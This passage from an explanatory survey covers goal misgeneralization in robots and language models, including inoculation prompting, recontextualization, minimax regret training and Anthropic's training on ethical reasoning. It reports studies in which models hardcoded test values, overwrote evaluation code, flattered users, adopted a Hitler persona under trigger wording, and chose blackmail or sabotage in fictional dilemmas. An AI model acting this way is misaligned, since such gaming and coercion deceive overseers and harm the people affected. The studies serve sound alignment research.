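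Masked IRL adds a *relevance mask*. The state consists of 19 numbers describing the robot's hand and the positions of the objects and the person. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the instruction and a description of the state, and marks each number j as relevant (mⱼ = 1) or irrelevant (mⱼ = 0). Training then includes a masking loss, averaged over the demonstrations:

L_mask = Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

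Here s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to its j-th number. Any resulting change in the reward is penalized if that number is irrelevant, but not if it is relevant, because the factor (1 − mⱼ) is then zero. The full objective is L_IRL + λ · L_mask, where L_IRL measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the earlier example with two inputs, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) on a cause c and a spurious feature s all fit the training data perfectly. The random amount averages ½, so an irrelevant input with weight w adds |w|/2 to the loss for each state. If the mask marks s as irrelevant, the three solutions have penalties of 0, ½ and ¼, so training favours the correct one, (1, 0). Each random change acts as an artificial distinguishing situation, in which the person has moved but the reward must stay the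 same.

A wrong mask would push training towards the wrong feature just as easily, so it matters how strictly the method applies the mask. Hwang and colleagues compared their penalty with setting the irrelevant numbers to zero. Zeroing did well with correct masks but poorly with GPT-4o's, probably because the reward model could never recover a relevant number that GPT-4o had wrongly removed. With the penalty, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh a mistake in the mask. Masked IRL matched the language-conditioned baseline with up to 4.7 times less data.

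People also give vague commands, such as "Stay away", without saying from what. For these, another language model, GPT-5, compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path bends away from the table, it rewrites the command as "Stay away from the table". The demonstration clarifies the words, and the clarified words then indicate which parts of the demonstration matter. The rewritten commands included the intended one 76.4% of the time. The masks improved as well:

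| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

Precision is the share of the numbers kept by the mask that were relevant. Recall is the share of the relevant numbers that the mask kept, and F1 combines the two. Vague commands mostly led to masks that kept too much, which leaves some spurious features unpenalised but rarely penalises a real cause. Clarification removed many of these extra features but slightly lowered recall, perhaps because a wrong guess about the object leaves the right one out of the mask.

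On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified commands picked the better of two trajectories 21.4% more often than the baseline did with vague commands. This figure is probably optimistic. The researchers ran the clarification step five times and trained on the most accurate round, which they could identify only because they knew the intended commands. They also tested only six simple preferences, each about a single object or person.

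For the test on a real robot, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The researchers measured *regret*, the true reward lost by choosing the trajectory that the learned reward ranks highest instead of the best one. Average regret was 59.4% lower than the baseline's with correct masks and 44.8% lower with GPT-4o's masks. The learned rewards were used only to choose among recorded trajectories, so no policy could push a spurious feature to extremes in the way the spinning robot arm did in Tien and colleagues' experiments.

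Masked IRL also needs a list of meaningful quantities to mask. Its designers supplied the laptop's position as a few numbers, but a robot that learns from camera images receives only pixels. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case by asking the human teacher to indicate what matters. In the paper's example, a robot learning to pick up a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl may instead learn to reach for the spot beside the bowl, and then fail when someone takes the bowl away. To prevent this, the teacher puts physical markers on relevant objects, such as the cup and the coffee machine, and describes the important features in words. The robot uses both during training to filter irrelevant details out of its images, and afterwards works without markers or instructions.

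The extra explanation takes effort, but Dai and colleagues expected it to reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs. In their user study, total teaching time fell and the robot did better in new situations. They use markers as well as words because some things, such as complicated constraints on a movement, are hard to describe. Because the teacher knows which objects guided the demonstration, relying on them also avoids a language model's guesswork. As with "get the coin", the teacher only has to mark the cup and doesn't need to notice the misleading correlation.

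## Does a clearer instruction change how a language model generalizes?

A clear instruction can change which task a language model carries out if the model has been trained to use instructions. Instructions have a less intuitive effect during training, where several teams have reduced an unwanted behaviour by requesting or permitting it in the prompts. This effect seems to depend more on how well the prompt fits the answers the model is trained on than on how clearly it states the intended task.

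### Instructions and ambiguous examples

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduces AmbiBench, a small benchmark that measures how people and models handle a specification that fits two tasks. Each sentence in the benchmark has two features. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. The model has to label each sentence X or Y, and only one of the features determines the label. There are three pairs of features, which makes six tasks, one for each feature.

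In the first experiment, the model received two labelled examples that fit both tasks, such as a hawk in a canyon (X) and a director in a museum (Y). It then had to label a hiker in a meadow, who is human but outdoors. The instruction either named the feature that mattered or replaced it with the words "category withheld".

When the instruction withheld the feature, people and many of the models scored about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. But people always picked out negation, perhaps because of an inductive bias that the models lacked. When the instruction named the feature, people scored perfectly on five of the six tasks. Two large OpenAI models trained with human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. The other models did poorly, including davinci, which has 175 billion parameters but had no such training, and smaller models that did have it. So a clear instruction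 overcame confounded examples only in models that were both large and trained on human feedback. Si and colleagues later found a similar divide between their two versions of GPT-3.

The second experiment withheld the feature and supplied up to twenty examples in which the two features varied independently. The chance that both features still fit after n examples is

2 · (½)ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ,

which is 1 in 16 after five examples and about 1 in 500,000 after twenty. An ideal learner would therefore need only a handful. The best model, text-davinci-002, did better than the human participants, who may have been tired or distracted, but every model fell well short of the ideal.

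Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned davinci, training it a little further on only 272 ambiguous examples from four of the tasks, and tested it on the other two. It caught up with text-davinci-002 and beat it over the first eight examples. A control model trained the same way, but on prompts in which only one feature varied, did not improve. The model learned to resolve ambiguity only from ambiguous prompts. The robots in Lian and colleagues' experiments had the same problem with instructions, since training gives a robot no incentive to use words that never add anything to the scene.

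The models in this study are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but any user could still run into the problem shown in one of its smaller experiments. An employee asks a model to write commands that create online storage for named people, and gives two examples. Both people happen to have Japanese names, and both commands put the storage in Japan. When asked to do the same for Margaret Richards, text-davinci-002 sometimes kept the Japanese location and sometimes chose another. It switched far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name of a given origin almost eliminated the problem for other names of that origin. Specifying the location in the instruction would presumably have worked too, but the employee would have had to notice that it was unclear.

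### When the input leaves out the answer

In the AmbiBench tasks, a better instruction can make the right answer clear. McMilin (2024), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, studied sentences with no right answer, such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager", where the model has to supply a pronoun. The sentence doesn't indicate the person's gender, and both boys and girls were teenagers in 1953, so the date should make no difference. But McMilin found that gender was correlated with both date and country in models ranging from BERT, an early language model, to GPT-4 Turbo.

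The proposed cause is selection bias in the training text. Suppose an encyclopedia covers 1 in 100 men from every period, but only 1 in 1,000 women born in 1850 and 1 in 100 born in 1980. Women make up 9% of the entries for people born in 1850 and 50% for those born in 1980, although they were half of the population both times. A model trained on the encyclopedia will learn that early dates go with "he". If a sentence goes on to mention that the person became a mother, the date no longer matters, because the model still contains the correlation but has better evidence to use.

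McMilin showed the same effect in a simulation. Two independent quantities became correlated in a dataset that kept only about 5% of the cases. The correlation badly distorted predictions when the input contained no cause of the answer, but hardly affected them when the input contained one.

This mechanism differs from the one in CoinRun, where the agent could see both the coin and the wall and learned to rely on the wall. McMilin describes the language models' spurious correlations as a last resort, which a model uses when it has nothing better. Making the models over a thousand times larger had relatively little effect on these correlations, while fine-tuning on instructions and human feedback had more. The ambiguity hypothesis holds in a simple form for sentences like these, because missing information brings out a spurious correlation and supplying the information suppresses it. But a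 model that guesses "he" is predicting the next word, as it was trained to do, in a case where nobody could know the answer, so it has not adopted a wrong goal.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

An instruction can also accompany the examples used in training. Suppose a developer has a set of prompts and answers that would teach a model a useful skill along with a bad habit. The obvious remedies are to correct the answers or to state the intended task more clearly. Two teams working at the same time tried something stranger, and both called it inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, followed the same steps:

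1. Identify the unwanted behaviour in the training answers.
2. Add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for this behaviour.
3. Fine-tune the model on the new prompts and the original answers.
4. Leave the instruction out when using the model.

In their simplest example, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals. When the added sentence was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

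Wichers and colleagues tested the method on a spurious feature. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In training, reviews that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance were always rated 3 or 4, and all others 0, 1 or 2. The test reviews had the opposite pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. The inoculation prompt described the spurious pattern: "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." With the best wording, the model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost because of the correlation. Sentences that attributed the pattern to food or shoe size worked much worse, so the prompt's meaning mattered.

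The same experiment also tested a clear statement of the intended task. The researchers trained the model with ordinary prompts and told it only at test time that ratings could range from 0 to 4 regardless of category. The statement made little difference, and even the worst inoculation prompt did substantially better.

Wichers and colleagues found the same in a coding experiment, where every training solution cheated by returning the exact value that one visible test checked for. Training with any of the four inoculation prompts, which asked for such cheating, worked better than asking for a general solution at test time. With two of the prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than before fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it still learned to follow instructions and write valid Python from the cheating solutions.

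The ambiguity hypothesis does not easily explain inoculation. If the training answers are in Spanish and the prompts don't mention language, the obvious rule to learn is "answer in Spanish". Adding a request for Spanish to the prompts makes the training data more ambiguous, because the answers then fit both "always answer in Spanish" and "answer in Spanish when told to" equally well. Inoculation still works because a model that already follows instructions has an inductive bias towards the second rule, so it tends not to answer in Spanish when an ordinary prompt doesn't ask for it.

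### How much is left to learn?

Tan and colleagues explain the effect by arguing that training changes a model most when the model finds the answers unlikely. A prompt that asks for Spanish already makes a Spanish answer likely, so training does less to make the model speak Spanish everywhere. To test this, they first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation prompt about as well as a direct request for Spanish. A similar prompt about Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.

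Wichers and colleagues put a similar idea into a formula. Let T* be how often the behaviour occurs in the training answers, and let T_s be how often the model already shows it before training when given the inoculation prompt. Then

change under an ordinary prompt = k · (T* − T_s),

where k is the share of the change that carries over from the inoculation prompt to an ordinary one. Suppose that 90% of the training answers cheat and that the model initially cheats 10% of the time. If training succeeds fully, fine-tuning with ordinary prompts raises this to 90%. If an inoculation prompt makes the untrained model cheat 80% of the time, training has only 10 points left to teach. With k = 1, the rate under an ordinary prompt rises from 10% to 20%. A weak prompt that produces 30% cheating leaves 60 points to teach, so the rate rises to 70%.

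In a small test of the formula with 32 combinations of traits and prompts, k was generally close to 1. The formula also predicts that the best inoculation prompts are those that bring out the most bad behaviour *before* training. The correlation between how much bad behaviour a prompt brought out and how well it worked as inoculation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other cases. The prediction could not be checked in a fifth case because the untrained model ignored the request to cheat.

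The method is sensitive to wording in ways the formula doesn't explain. One experiment trained a model on conversations in which the user's answer to a maths problem was always right, which taught it to agree with wrong answers too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this effect. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

Inoculation can also suppress a wanted trait if the prompt brings out that trait too, because the model then has less of it left to learn from training. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers that were both empathetic and playful, and tried to block only the playfulness. The model didn't learn empathy either, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic. Blocking brevity in answers that were brief and playful worked well, since brief answers aren't especially playful.

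The main practical limit is that the developer must know about the unwanted behaviour to describe it. A designer who hasn't noticed that the coin is always next to the wall can't write an inoculation prompt about walls. A vaguer prompt is sometimes enough. Tan and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this for three different datasets, one of which contained only eccentric tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Models fine-tuned on insecure code with this prompt still learned to write it, even though the behaviour spread much less to other conversations.

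### Which condition does the model learn?

An inoculation prompt usually has the same wording in every training example. The model could therefore learn to misbehave when asked to, or to misbehave whenever the prompt's wording resembles the one from training. Both rules fit the data, so the instruction can introduce spurious features of its own.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models often learn something closer to the second rule. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The resulting models gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor a model fine-tuned on secure code did so.

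Another experiment used a dataset in which 90 answers, among some 3,000 harmless ones, matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, and the questions for those 90 all asked for an unusual format. Models trained on this data and tested with that format gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt (a general instruction placed before the conversation), seven of the ten called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. It was also substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A model that had learned to adopt an unexpected character only when told to would not have called itself Hitler under that instruction.

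With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of these models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the behaviour in every training run, and it came back only under prompts very close to the original. The researchers caution against treating either result as typical.

Varying the wording doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In an older dataset, users ask for insecure code in many ways, always for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained on it seemed safe under ordinary prompts, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions had a similar educational framing. For GPT-4o models trained on the same data, the figure was 0.3%.

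Training a model on its own answers helped more. In one test, the inoculation prompt asked for obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. With that prompt present, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after it was trained on another model's answers, compared with 11.6% after it was trained on its own. Training on its own answers also stopped the opposite instruction from triggering any misalignment.

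Dubiński and colleagues still think inoculation may be worth using, because it often removes the behaviour under ordinary prompts. But a developer who tests only with ordinary prompts will overestimate how well it worked.

### Permitting what the answers avoid

Inoculation trains a model on a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training, so the developer can use one prompt to generate them and another to train on them. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) uses this method. The model first answers prompts that discourage a misbehaviour, such as exploiting a faulty test. The developer scores the answers with the usual, imperfect reward, then trains the model on them as though they were responses to prompts that *permit* the misbehaviour.

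The paper reports that, even with the same flawed reward, this stopped models from learning four bad habits: satisfying the scoring criteria at the expense of quality, writing special cases to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the code that evaluates them, and flattering users.

Wichers and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of why the mismatch helps. Suppose a model cheats 10% of the time when told not to, 30% under an ordinary prompt and 60% when the prompt permits cheating. Suppose also that the reward mistakenly favours cheating, so selecting the best-scoring answers adds 20 percentage points to each rate. The table uses k = 1.

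| Prompt for writing answers | Prompt in training | Cheating in selected answers | Cheating before training, with the training prompt | Ordinary rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 50% | 30% | 30% + 20 = 50% |
| Permits cheating | Permits cheating | 80% | 60% | 30% + 20 = 50% |
| Discourages cheating | Permits cheating | 30% | 60% | 30% − 30 = 0% |

These figures are invented, and real training wouldn't follow them exactly. In the last row, the answers contain less cheating than the training prompt would have produced, so training reduces cheating even though cheating is rewarded. The middle row shows inoculation with freshly written answers, which has no benefit here because the permissive prompt also leads to more cheating in the answers. Inoculation of this kind may still prevent broader harm. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic, the developer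 of the Claude models, in which inoculation during reinforcement learning substantially reduced emergent misalignment.

The opposite mismatch can increase cheating. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, GPT-4o-mini cheated more after training, even though it trained only on honest solutions. Those solutions were written in response to prompts that encouraged cheating, but the training prompts did not encourage it. The formula explains this result only if "behaviour" includes the reasoning in the answers.

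On this evidence, a prompt that clearly states the intended task can be the wrong one to train with. If the prompt is "write a general solution" and the reward favours cheating, the model learns to cheat when asked for honest work. A prompt that says cheating is acceptable describes the training more accurately, so it leaves the model with less to unlearn. The prompt still needs clear language, as the failure of the sentence about shoe size shows, but it has to describe the behaviour that training rewards.

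### Training on reasons

The methods above change only the prompt. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) changed the answers so that they explained the right action as well as showing it. The tests were fictional dilemmas in which a model working on its own could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22% of trials.

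The researchers at Anthropic first generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted the temptation. They then generated new answers with an added system prompt about matters such as honesty, openness and leaving final decisions to humans, and removed this prompt before training. In these answers, the model made the same choices but discussed the ethics of the situation more. In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. Sizes below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

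| Training data | Size | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, right action with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The difference between 15% and 3% is some of the best evidence so far that a richer specification helps, because both sets of answers demonstrated the right action in nearly the same situations. The plain answers fit the narrow rule "don't take this kind of bait" as well as they fit any general principle, and the explanations helped to distinguish the rule from the principle.

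Still, the reasons may not explain all of the improvement. The added prompt also made the answers more open and more deferential to humans, which could have helped by itself. The advice dataset is similarly hard to interpret because, in the last step, Claude rewrote each answer to agree better with the constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%. Rewriting could have improved the reasons, the advice itself or both.

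Part of the method resembles recontextualization. The answers came from a better prompt than the one used in training, so they were better than those the training prompt would have produced. Kutasov and colleagues also tried pairing well-behaved answers with a "ruthless" training prompt that told the model to stop at nothing. This reduced misaligned behaviour further, as the formula predicts.

Training on dilemmas like those in the original tests reduced misalignment on those tests but not on separate automated audits, so low test scores did not reliably predict behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. In an older version of the audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned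 behaviour, though its training data resembled the tests least.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. The combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a related experiment the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models did not fully apply the description of Claude they had learned to themselves. They gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe.

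The evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the methods work and don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating.

### Is the task unclear, or the situation?

Kutasov and colleagues also asked why the earlier Claude models had resorted to blackmail. They considered whether some part of the training had rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a lack of relevant safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools the model could use in the tests. They think that in situations unlike that training, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acting as an AI in such a story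 might.

Two results fit this account. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced misaligned actions in the tests, though the researchers did not design the stories to cover blackmail or the tests' other temptations.

If this is right, at least part of the ambiguity was about the situation rather than the task. An instruction such as "never blackmail anyone" can be clear and still leave open whether the people in the emails are real or the model is writing a character's lines. A model that would refuse to blackmail a real person might reasonably write a blackmail scene for a novel.

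One way to check is to repeat a test and tell the model plainly that the people in it are real. If the model then behaves better, its uncertainty about the situation contributed to its earlier behavior. If it doesn't, it may not have believed the statement, or it may have believed it and acted the same way.

By Shah and colleagues' definition, harmful behaviour towards people the model takes to be real is goal misgeneralization only if it is also consistent with some other goal that the model's training left open. A model that had very little safety training with tools may simply have kept an old habit in the new setting. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to name the other goal and test whether it predicts what the model does in further situations.

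## Can more informative training data do the same job?

More informative training data can correct a misgeneralized goal without any change to the reward, and in CoinRun a small amount is enough. It is harder to find or create situations that distinguish the intended goal from its proxies, and to give correct feedback in them. Several teams have therefore built learners that look for such situations themselves or ask a person about them.

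### How many coins have to move?

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that differed only in how often the coin appeared at a random place in their training levels. Randomly placing the coin in just 2% of those levels made the agents miss it far less often in the test levels, and raising the percentage reduced the misses further.

The coins don't have to move far, either. Varying their position within the last fifth of the level was enough for Shah and colleagues' agent. As with the longer episodes in Monster Gridworld, the agent only needed to encounter some situations that distinguished the two goals.

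In a maze, a similar change was less effective. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept going to that corner when they moved the cheese. They then trained other agents with the cheese scattered over a gradually larger region around the corner. These agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. A designer therefore can't assume that the amount of variation needed in one environment will be enough in another.

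The order of the data may matter too. Brown and Young trained 96 further maze agents in two stages, each with its own goal object, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then on a black cross would learn to value black less than one whose first goal had been a red ring. This suggests that it is safer to include distinguishing levels from the start, although the experiments don't show that such levels would fail if they came late, because nothing in the second stage penalised the old preference.

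### Why training can overlook rare levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, explains how an agent can encounter training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy and still learn the proxy. In its main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the corner.

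A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

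Real training rarely finds the very best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider every policy whose average return is within some small amount ε of the best. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Their Theorem 1 states that if

α ≤ ε,

then at least one of these nearly optimal policies pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than β · C short of the best return on the intended goal.

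Suppose that 1% of training levels distinguish the goals (α = 0.01) and that training stops within 0.02 of the best return (ε = 0.02). Suppose also that the best policy earns 1 in every level. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 1 in 99% of the levels and, at worst, 0 in the others:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

This return is only 0.01 below the best, so the mouse counts as trained even though it has pursued the corner in every level. If 90% of the levels in deployment distinguish the goals, the same mouse earns a return of 0.1 in deployment.

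Training for longer would help only up to a point. To exclude this mouse, training would have to reach a return less than 0.01 below the best. Even then, a mouse that went to the corner in half of the distinguishing levels would lose only 0.005.

Theorem 1 shows that such a policy can pass, but not that training will produce it, because the theorem does not account for inductive bias. A learner that recognises cheese more easily than corners might learn the right goal even without distinguishing levels.

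### Searching for the levels where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose replacing the fixed mix of training levels with one chosen by an adversary, which is another part of the training program. The adversary picks the mix that maximizes the policy's average *regret*. Regret in a level is the best possible return minus the return the policy earns there. Training then looks for the policy that minimizes this maximum average regret, an objective known as *minimax expected regret*.

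In the example above, the corner-seeking mouse has an average regret of 0.01 on the ordinary training mix. An adversary that chooses only distinguishing levels raises this to 1, so the mouse no longer looks nearly optimal.

Theorem 2 states that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum earns within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever the values of α and β. The proof is short:

1. A policy that is best in every level has zero regret everywhere, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0.
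2. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has a worst-case regret of at most ε.
3. The deployment mix is one of the mixes the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret there is also at most ε.

With ε = 0.02, the mouse would earn at least 0.98 in deployment instead of 0.1. The guarantee assumes an adversary that always finds the worst mix, though it weakens only gradually if the adversary is imperfect. It also covers only levels the adversary can choose, so if none of them has the cheese away from the corner, the adversary can't expose the problem.

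An adversary that looked for low returns would work less well. In a level where the cheese is walled off, every policy earns 0, so this adversary could choose that level for every policy and teach the agent nothing. The regret in that level is also 0, so an adversary that looked for high regret would not choose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training to maximize worst-case return can misgeneralize when some levels offer little return to any policy.

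This approach addresses Starace's objection that a designer who doesn't know which correlation is spurious can't tell what to vary. The adversary searches for any level in which the agent does worse than it could, so the designer never has to identify the corner as a proxy.

### How well does the search work?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, with several methods that approximate minimax regret. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and tested every agent on distinguishing levels only. The last column shows the approximate share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed to produce the intended behaviour.

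| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun would therefore have been too little in two of these three environments.

The regret-based methods keep a store of levels in which the agent's regret seems high and train on those levels repeatedly. The most flexible one, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL worked in all three environments at every share above zero, even 1 in 100,000, when the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level. When the training mix contained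 no distinguishing levels, it could still succeed if its edits could create some.

Outside small mazes, the best possible return is usually impossible to calculate, so a more realistic version of the method uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level. Suppose the best possible return is 1, the agent's highest so far is 0.5 and it now earns 0.4. The true regret is 0.6, but the estimate is only 0.1, so the adversary may discard a level from which the agent has a lot to learn. Something like this happened with keys and chests. The distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent seldom achieved a high return by chance, and ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

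### The reward has to be right in exactly those levels

Regret-based training gets more information out of a good specification but still needs one, because it uses the reward function both to find the levels where the agent does badly and to correct the agent there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. This holds in their mazes, because the program rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese wherever it is. If the reward were wrong in those levels, the adversary would still select them, and the agent would get extra training in the wrong goal.

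This limits its use for tasks that people judge. In the code-checking example from Friedl and colleagues, the engineer's feedback is wrong in exactly the cases where an honest answer differs from a prediction of the engineer's label. If an adversary used that feedback to measure regret, an honest model would appear to have regret and a model that imitated the engineer would not.

Better instruments can turn some of these cases into usable training data. Friedl and colleagues cite Neptune, whose position astronomers could only infer until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A better testing tool could similarly reveal hidden flaws in code. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask a model about.

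Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, rely more on the specification. They also start from the problem that an average can hide rare failures. Suppose two driving models imitate people, and hazards make up 1 in 10,000 situations. Model A's loss (a measure of error) is 0.01 lower than model B's in routine driving and 10 higher in hazards. On average, A's loss is still about 0.009 lower, so A looks better although it is far more dangerous.

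Their solution is to write many separate requirements. Each consists of a loss function ℓ, its own distribution of situations D and a threshold τ for an acceptable loss. Training tries to minimise the probability that a randomly chosen requirement fails:

P(average of ℓ on D > τ)

A requirement about hazards can have as much weight as one about routine driving, no matter how rare hazards are on the road. Once the model meets the routine requirement, driving even better in routine conditions can't make up for hitting obstacles.

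The designer can also hold some requirements back and test the trained model on them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how many this takes. To estimate within ε, and with confidence 1 − δ, how much worse a model does on the whole population of requirements than on those used in training, their simplest method needs

N = 8 · ln(4/δ) / ε²

new requirements. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 3,500. Even this precision is coarse, because the method squares the amount by which each loss exceeds its threshold. If every requirement failed by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the score would be only 0.09.

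The guarantee also assumes that the requirements are random draws from everything the designer cares about. A designer who never noticed that the coin was always beside the wall would leave cases where it is elsewhere out of both the training and test requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose faithful requirements.

### When the data leave out the cause

In CoinRun and the mazes, the agent could see both the intended goal and the proxy. A harder case arises when the real cause is missing from the data. Suppose a model predicts whether people will buy ice cream from whether they are wearing shorts, but has no information about the weather. In sunshine, 90% of people in shorts buy an ice cream, and otherwise 25% do. If q is the share of people in shorts whom the data recorded in sunshine, then

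P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9 · q + 0.25 · (1 − q).

In a sunny town where q is 0.8, the answer is 77%. In a cloudy town where q is 0.2, it is 38%. A model trained on equal numbers of people in shorts from both towns will predict 57.5%, which is wrong in both. More data from the same towns will only make the model's estimate of 57.5% more precise, and data from a third town will only shift the average. To do better, the model needs either training data with the same share of sunshine as the place where people will use it, or an extra input such as the weather or the name of the town.

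The mistake can be worse if someone acts on the prediction. Sunshine causes people both to wear shorts and to buy ice cream, so an ice cream seller who gave away shorts would not sell more ice cream. A model trained only to predict sales from clothing can do so without learning this. The concern is greatest for large networks that are trained to predict a fixed dataset and then used to make decisions.

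A neural network may be able to infer variables that nobody recorded, but several hidden variables might explain the same fixed dataset. If the data also mention sunscreen and crowded beaches, a network may work out that something links them to shorts and ice cream. Gregor Mendel similarly inferred hereditary factors before anyone could observe DNA, but he intervened by deliberately crossing plants. Without a label or an intervention of the kind de Haan and colleagues used, the network may not be able to tell which explanation is right.

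Another reply is that a language model can learn about causes by reading. Its training text includes textbooks, scientific papers and everyday explanations of why people buy ice cream, so the model can learn the results of interventions it never made. People also learn most of their science by reading rather than by running their own experiments.

A third reply is that scale will remove the confusion, because a correct causal account describes a large, varied dataset more concisely than a long list of correlations does. But a network may keep both, because the correlations still help it predict its training data.

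The argument holds for a model that sees only shorts, but it is much weaker for one that has read about the weather and can see other clues in its input. Even then, the model has to use the right cause as well as learn it. When Zhang and colleagues moved an object, the robot model π0.5 shifted its internal attention to the object's new position but usually sent the arm to the old one.

### Learners that choose what to ask about

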